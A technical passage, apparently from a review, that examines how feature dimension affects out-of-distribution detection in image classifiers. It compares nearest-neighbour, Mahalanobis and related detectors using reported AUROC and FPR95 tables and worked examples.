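| 100 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.62 |

The signal and the noise now both grow in proportion to d, so adding coordinates hardly helps. The likelihood ratio still separates the groups almost perfectly at large d because it uses the direction of the shift, where the shared factor makes little difference. The near-independence condition in Lee and Jeon's theorem excludes data of this kind.

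Round Gaussians also favour simple scores. When the ID data form one round cloud, distance from the centre gives the same information as the density, so a detector can succeed without learning the shape of the data. This advantage disappears on the circle in the *phepy* benchmark, even in two dimensions. Simulated classes also usually have equal spread, while some real classes are far more varied than others.

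Simulated benchmarks also depend on an assumption about how OOD data differ from in-distribution data. The difference can be in one coordinate, in all of them or in the directions that separate the classes, and this choice can reverse the effect of dimension on separability. In a neural network, training shapes both the noise and the directions in which new inputs differ, so adding a feature can change all the other features.

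## What happens in the features of neural networks

Many detectors score the features of a trained network instead of raw pixels. The networks in this section compute between a few hundred and about two thousand features for each image. As in the simulated Gaussian clouds, noise from all the coordinates can hide a fixed difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and fitting a covariance matrix adds error. But how training shapes the features often matters more than how many there are.

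### Training concentrates ID features in few directions

A classifier with K classes has a weight vector w_c for each class. It multiplies the feature vector h by each of these and converts the K outputs into probabilities p_c. For an image of class y, the usual training loss is −ln p_y, and its gradient with respect to h is

Σ p_c·w_c − w_y.

The coefficients in this sum add up to zero, so the gradient lies in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions. With ten classes and 512 features, training pushes the features along at most nine directions, and they change along the other 503 only as a side effect. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around their class mean, which researchers call neural collapse.

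*Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks* (Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues, 2024) tracked this concentration through the layers of several image networks. It measured the concentration by the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For example, if features have a variance of 1 in nine directions and 0.01 in the other 503, their covariance matrix has a stable rank of 9.05, although its ordinary rank is 512.

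In a VGG-13 network trained on CIFAR-10, the stable rank of the features rises through the early layers and then drops sharply. The stable rank of the weights drops at almost the same layer. The same pattern appeared in other architectures and datasets, as long as there were fairly few ID classes.

The feature dimension is therefore larger than the number of directions that matter to the classifier. However, as with data near a flat surface, a low stable rank reduces the noise in Euclidean distance but not in Mahalanobis distance.

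### Subspace Nearest Neighbor

The best-known attempt to reduce the dimension for OOD detection is Subspace Nearest Neighbor, the 2023 method of Ghosal and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The network computes a feature vector h with m entries.
2. For each class, it multiplies every feature by that class's weight, which gives the feature's contribution to the class.
3. It adds up only the s largest contributions and ignores the rest. If the contributions are 3, 1, 0.5 and −2 and s = 2, the output is 4 instead of 2.5.
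4. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss on these outputs. The selected features can differ between classes and between images.
5. At test time, the detector scales the feature vector to length 1 and measures its distance to the k-th nearest training vector. A long distance means OOD.

The main experiment used a DenseNet-101 with m = 342, s = 85 and k = 20. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and six OOD sets, average FPR95 fell from 47.21% for ordinary nearest-neighbour detection to 31.25%, while classification accuracy stayed at about 75%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, FPR95 on near-OOD data fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, barely below the 50.6% of the energy score, which uses only the outputs of an ordinarily trained network.

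Ghosal and colleagues tried selecting between 5% and 75% of the features and got the best result with 25%. Performance was worse at 5%, or about 17 features, but still better than with ordinary training. The best percentage depended on the network and the data. They selected 5% of the features for a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR datasets but 35% for a ResNet-101 on a hundred ImageNet classes. They chose these percentages using images of random noise rather than the OOD test sets.

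### Fewer dimensions or different training?

Subspace Nearest Neighbor changes the training but still measures distance in all m features. The next table compares several ways of training the same network on CIFAR-100, all with nearest-neighbour scores. Dropout methods set some features or weights to zero during training.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2% | 0.853 |
| 85 most relevant features per class | 31.3% | 0.908 |
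| 85 random features per class | 42.2% | 0.850 |
| 85 least relevant features per class | 64.0% | 0.808 |
| Adaptive dropout | 51.4% | 0.816 |
| Ordinary (unit) dropout | 63.0% | 0.814 |
| Targeted dropout | 69.2% | 0.798 |

Selecting 85 features at random lowers FPR95 by only 5 points and slightly lowers AUROC. Most of the gain therefore depends on which features the network learns to use. Training on the most relevant features may still reduce their intrinsic dimension. Ghosal and colleagues show that the last layer's weights become sparser, but weight sparsity doesn't measure how many directions the features vary in.

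Reducing the dimension of a trained network's features is a cleaner test, because training stays the same. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) did this on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the 128 directions in which the training features vary most. For the full thousand-class ImageNet-1K, it kept between 512 and 2,048. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD data, in that order.

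| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, reduced | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis, reduced | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.77, 0.86 |
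| Relative Mahalanobis, reduced | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.77, 0.87 |

Nearest-neighbour detection hardly changes on the first three datasets. We would expect this if the discarded directions have little variance, since they would then contribute little to Euclidean distance. High feature dimension did not limit the detector on these datasets.

Reducing the dimension greatly improves Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Error in the estimated covariance can't explain the CIFAR-100 result, because estimating one matrix for 512 features from 50,000 images loses almost nothing (√(1 − d/n) is 0.995). The discarded directions must have hurt detection more than independent noise would. If the reduction had kept all the signal and removed only independent noise, the fixed-shift formula would predict a rise in near-OOD AUROC from 0.59 to about 0.67, but it rose to 0.74.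 ID data may vary in many of the discarded directions at once, for example, or OOD data may vary less in them than ID data do.

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, reaches 0.80 on the same data without discarding anything. It subtracts the squared distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to all the training data together, from the squared distance to the nearest class:

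D_k² − D_0².

In a direction where the class means coincide, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so the two terms cancel and noise in that direction doesn't affect the score. The background Gaussian takes the place of p_out in a likelihood ratio. The problem with plain Mahalanobis distance was therefore the weight it gave to uninformative directions, and a better score fixes this without reducing the dimension.

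The cancellation can also make OOD points harder to detect. If an OOD point deviates by ten standard deviations in such a direction, both squared distances grow by 100 and the relative score stays the same.

On ImageNet-1K, reducing the dimension of the features makes both plain detectors worse. Lakkapragada and colleagues suspect that the reduction removes dimensions that are important for the nearest-neighbour detector. This is plausible, since the means of a thousand classes can span 999 directions.

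### Feature dimension in later comparisons

Later comparisons often leave out these two methods, which makes them hard to rank against other detectors. *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space* (Cha and Lee, 2025) compares detectors on ImageNet-1K but excludes any that require extra training, including Subspace Nearest Neighbor. It does include the two full-dimensional detectors that these methods were meant to improve. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for three networks, each with its standard number of features.

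| Detector | DenseNet-201 (1,920) | WideResNet-50 (2,048) | ViT-B/32 (768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.77, 0.86 | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.93 | 0.75, 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.70, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.85 |
| ViM | 0.71, 0.89 | 0.70, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.91 |

On far-OOD data, nearest neighbours do better than the highest class probability with WideResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but not with DenseNet-201. On near-OOD data, they do no better than it with any of the three networks. The number of features doesn't explain these differences. DenseNet-201 and WideResNet-50 have nearly the same number, yet the near-OOD AUROC of Mahalanobis distance is 0.55 in one and 0.74 in the other. ViT-B/32 has fewer than half as many features as WideResNet-50 but almost the same AUROC with Mahalanobis distance.

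*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) looked for unfamiliar objects in road scenes and found a similar split between architectures. Its detector stores 100,000 local feature vectors from the training images and scores each location in an image by its average distance to the three nearest stored vectors. The paper reports average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that are really OOD, averaged over thresholds.

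Two of the networks that Galesso and colleagues tested have 384 features per location. On the RoadAnomaly benchmark, nearest-neighbour detection reached an average precision of 79% with one of them, a vision transformer (ViT), but only 41% with the other, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. They then trained versions of both with different numbers of features. ConvNeXt improved greatly with fewer features, while ViT did best at its default size. If the curse of dimensionality were general, ViT would also have improved with fewer features.

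They suspected that the difference came from the transformer's "heads", which compute separate groups of features. To test this, they divided ConvNeXt's features into independent groups while keeping the total at 384. Three groups worked best, and performance dropped sharply with fewer. ViT also did much worse with fewer heads. The way features are organised therefore affects detection even when their number is fixed. Detection performance also varied greatly during training and tended to peak before the network had finished learning its main task.

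Galesso and colleagues still conclude that high dimension somewhat harms nearest-neighbour methods. The ConvNeXt result supports this, although retraining a network with fewer features changes the features themselves as well as their number.

### Where more dimensions stop helping

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) varied the dimension without retraining the network. They modelled each class as a Gaussian and scored each new point by the probability that it belongs to a class not yet seen. When all classes share a covariance matrix, this score is nearly equivalent to the relative Mahalanobis distance. They also tried a separate covariance matrix for each class, either full, with a prior that pulls the matrices towards a common one, or diagonal.

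The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC at full dimension. The CIFAR networks have 512 features and the ImageNet network, a ViT-B/16, has 768.

| Covariance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.898, 0.924 | 0.802, 0.830 | 0.793, 0.927 |
| Full, per class | 0.906, 0.935 | 0.792, 0.812 | 0.707, 0.863 |
| Diagonal, per class | 0.891, 0.909 | 0.792, 0.829 | 0.806, 0.909 |

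Separate full covariance matrices for each class do best on CIFAR-10, where each class has about ten training images per feature. They do worst on ImageNet-1K, where most classes have fewer than two images per feature and the model has about 295 million variances and covariances to estimate. On CIFAR-100, where each class has about one image per feature, they again do worse than a shared matrix. Errors in estimating the covariances would produce this pattern.

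Linderman and colleagues expected the full model to improve on ImageNet-1K if they reduced the dimension, so they used PCA to keep different numbers of directions. OOD detection with the full model levelled off at 128 dimensions, and classification accuracy levelled off at around 256. The diagonal models did considerably better than the full one, especially on near-OOD data.

The full model's performance plateaued after the first 128 directions, a milder effect than the decline expected from the curse of dimensionality. The prior may have helped prevent a decline by limiting how far a poorly estimated covariance matrix can deviate from the shared one. At 768 dimensions, a simpler covariance raised near-OOD AUROC by about 0.10, so the choice of model mattered more than the number of features alone would suggest.

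### Separable by a line, but which one?

Some evidence suggests that more features make ID and OOD data easier to separate. Cha and Lee trained small networks on two-dimensional toy data and labelled each point on a grid as ID or OOD by its distance from the training data. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features of these points. As the number of features rose from 16 to 256, the classifier separated the two groups more clearly.

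The extra features make the linear classifier more flexible. Its boundary in the original plane is a contour of a weighted sum of the features, and a sum of 256 curved functions can follow a complicated shape better than a sum of 16 can. The extra features add no new information here, because they are all functions of the same two inputs. Optimal separability therefore stays the same, while a linear rule gets closer to it.

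On real images, a linear classifier using a ResNet's features separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of at least 0.9996, so the features contain the information needed to tell these datasets apart. But the classifier was trained on labelled SVHN images, which an OOD detector doesn't have. Without such examples, a Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.948 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the VGG-13 network of Uematsu and colleagues. A hyperplane that separates house numbers from the ID data also may not work for other OOD data. If handwritten digits differed from the ID data in a direction perpendicular to the one in which house numbers differ, the same hyperplane would do no better than chance.

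Cha and Lee also propose a detector that needs no OOD examples. It takes 300 training points from the class that the network predicts for the test point and finds the hyperplane that separates them from the test point with the widest margin. The score is half the width of that margin, which equals half the Euclidean distance from the test point to the convex hull of the 300 points, the smallest convex region that contains them.

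This makes the method another distance score. In 2,048 dimensions, 300 points span at most 299 dimensions, so a new ID point will almost never fall inside their convex hull. A hyperplane can therefore separate almost any test point, ID or OOD, from the sample, and only distance distinguishes ID points from OOD points. On ImageNet-1K, the method's near-OOD AUROC was 0.72 to 0.77 across the three networks, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for nearest neighbours.

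Theorems on "stochastic separation" describe a similar effect. Gorban and Tyukin showed in 2017 that, in high enough dimension and under suitable conditions, a hyperplane can separate any one point in a random sample from all the others with high probability. This holds for ID points too, so the fact that a point can be separated from the others is not evidence that it is OOD.

Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, extends the idea to two distributions, such as the features of two classes. The coordinates must be independent, the two means must differ, and the sum of the variances must stay below a fixed bound as the dimension n grows. The bound is meant to capture low intrinsic dimension. According to the theorem, projecting both distributions onto a suitable direction then separates them with high probability once n is large enough.

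These conditions are not sufficient as stated. Suppose the first coordinate follows N(1, 1) in one group and N(0, 1) in the other, and all other coordinates are zero. The means differ and the total variance is 1 in each group, but every direction that distinguishes the means gives an AUROC of 0.76, however large n is. The proof holds the gap between the projected means fixed as n grows, but along a random direction this gap shrinks like 1/√n, as does the projected noise.

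The conclusion does hold if the gap stays the same size while the noise along the chosen direction shrinks. This happens, for example, when a fixed total variance and a fixed shift are both spread evenly over all n coordinates. The shift, measured in standard deviations, then grows like √n, which is the earlier case in which every coordinate shifts. Zhang suggests using the direction from one mean to the other, which again requires knowing the OOD mean.

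### What the network throws away

Reducing the dimension can remove noise, but it can also remove the difference between ID and OOD data. Uematsu and colleagues argue that this happens inside the network. A network trained on CIFAR-10 does not need to recognize the shapes of digits, so its low-rank weights filter out most of what distinguishes one SVHN image from another, leaving mainly the average characteristics of the dataset.

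The network's predictions support this account. VGG-13 assigned CIFAR-10 test images almost equally to the ten classes, as it should, but distributed the OOD images much less evenly. Its predictions for SVHN were about as uneven as if it had used only four classes equally, and for MNIST only three. For CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the ID data more, the equivalent number was about eight.

But losing information about OOD images did not make them harder to detect in this case. Mahalanobis distance worked erratically in the early layers, depending on the OOD dataset, but consistently well after the drop in stable rank. ID features keep most of their length through the low-rank weights, while OOD features lose much of theirs and gather near the origin. Optimal separability can't rise from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its features from the one before, but a simple score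 can still improve if the layer removes variation that made the score less accurate.

Uematsu and colleagues built a detector on this effect. It measures what share of a feature vector's length lies in the directions that the next layer's weights use. When they counted every direction with a nonzero weight, AUROC was 0.47 on MNIST and 0.70 on CIFAR-100. Leaving out directions with very small singular values raised it to 0.978 on MNIST and to 0.901 on CIFAR-100, about the same as Mahalanobis distance.

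Loss of information becomes fatal when the network maps an OOD image to the same features as an ID image. Some methods of evidential deep learning, which trains a network to report its own uncertainty, depend on a density in feature space. As Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, explain, such a method computes the evidence that an input x belongs to class y as

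N · p̂(y) · p(f(x) | y),

where N is the number of training points, p̂(y) is the share of them in class y, and f(x) is the feature vector. The input enters this formula only through f(x). Suppose f keeps two numbers that are enough to tell the ID classes apart, and an OOD image differs from an ID image only in a third. The two images then get exactly the same evidence, and no improvement to the density model can change that.

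### Principal and residual directions

A detector can avoid choosing between too many and too few dimensions by scoring two parts of the feature vector separately. The principal part lies in the directions where ID features vary most, and the residual part lies in the rest. Suppose the feature vector has 512 dimensions and nine principal directions. The table shows the AUROC of squared Mahalanobis distance for two kinds of OOD data, calculated with the fixed-shift formula and exact parameters.

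| Directions used | Shift of 5 standard deviations, principal | Shift of 10 standard deviations, residual |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 9 principal | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 503 residual | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Using all directions hides the principal shift, and keeping only nine misses the residual shift completely. If the detector standardises the two distances and takes the larger, its AUROC is above 0.95 in both cases. The split doesn't require OOD examples, but it does require choosing how many directions count as principal.

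ViM (virtual-logit matching), one of the detectors in the ImageNet table, uses a similar split. It treats the length of the residual part as the output of an additional "OOD" class, which is compared with the network's ordinary outputs. In the comparison by Cha and Lee, ViM beats the highest class probability on far-OOD data in all three networks, by between 0.03 and 0.07. On near-OOD data it does no better in any of them and clearly worse in two. This suggests that far-OOD images deviate more from the principal directions than near-OOD images do. Using the residual directions would then help least on near-OOD data, where detection is hardest.

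### Normalising the features

Nearest-neighbour detectors often divide each feature vector by its length before computing distances, as Subspace Nearest Neighbor does. Ghosal and colleagues also normalise the features for their Mahalanobis baseline, because earlier studies found that this improves its performance.

Suppose the feature vectors of an ID class all point in the same direction, and their lengths have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. An OOD vector also has length 10, but its direction differs by 10 degrees. It lies 1.7 from the class mean, closer than many of the ID vectors. After every vector is normalised to length 1, the ID vectors coincide and the OOD vector is 0.17 away from them, so distance to the class mean separates the two perfectly.

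Varying feature lengths are a particular problem when classes share a covariance matrix. Linderman and colleagues found that some ImageNet classes have larger variances than average in nearly every direction, while others have smaller ones. If these differences come only from the lengths of the feature vectors, normalisation would make the classes' spreads more alike. Linderman and colleagues instead gave each class its own scale factor in the diagonal model. This raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K only from 0.806 to 0.810 and lowered it on both CIFAR datasets.

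Normalisation can also remove the information that distinguishes OOD data. An OOD point of length 5 in the direction of the class mean is easy to detect before normalisation and impossible to detect afterwards. Uematsu and colleagues found that OOD features tend to gather near the origin, so this case is realistic. Short feature vectors tend to produce small class outputs, so a detector can use those outputs to recover some of the lost information.

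Cha and Lee divided their distance score by the network's largest class output. AUROC rose in five of the six comparisons on ImageNet-1K, for example from 0.75 to 0.78 on near-OOD data with DenseNet-201. In the sixth, on far-OOD data with WideResNet-50, it fell from 0.93 to 0.92.
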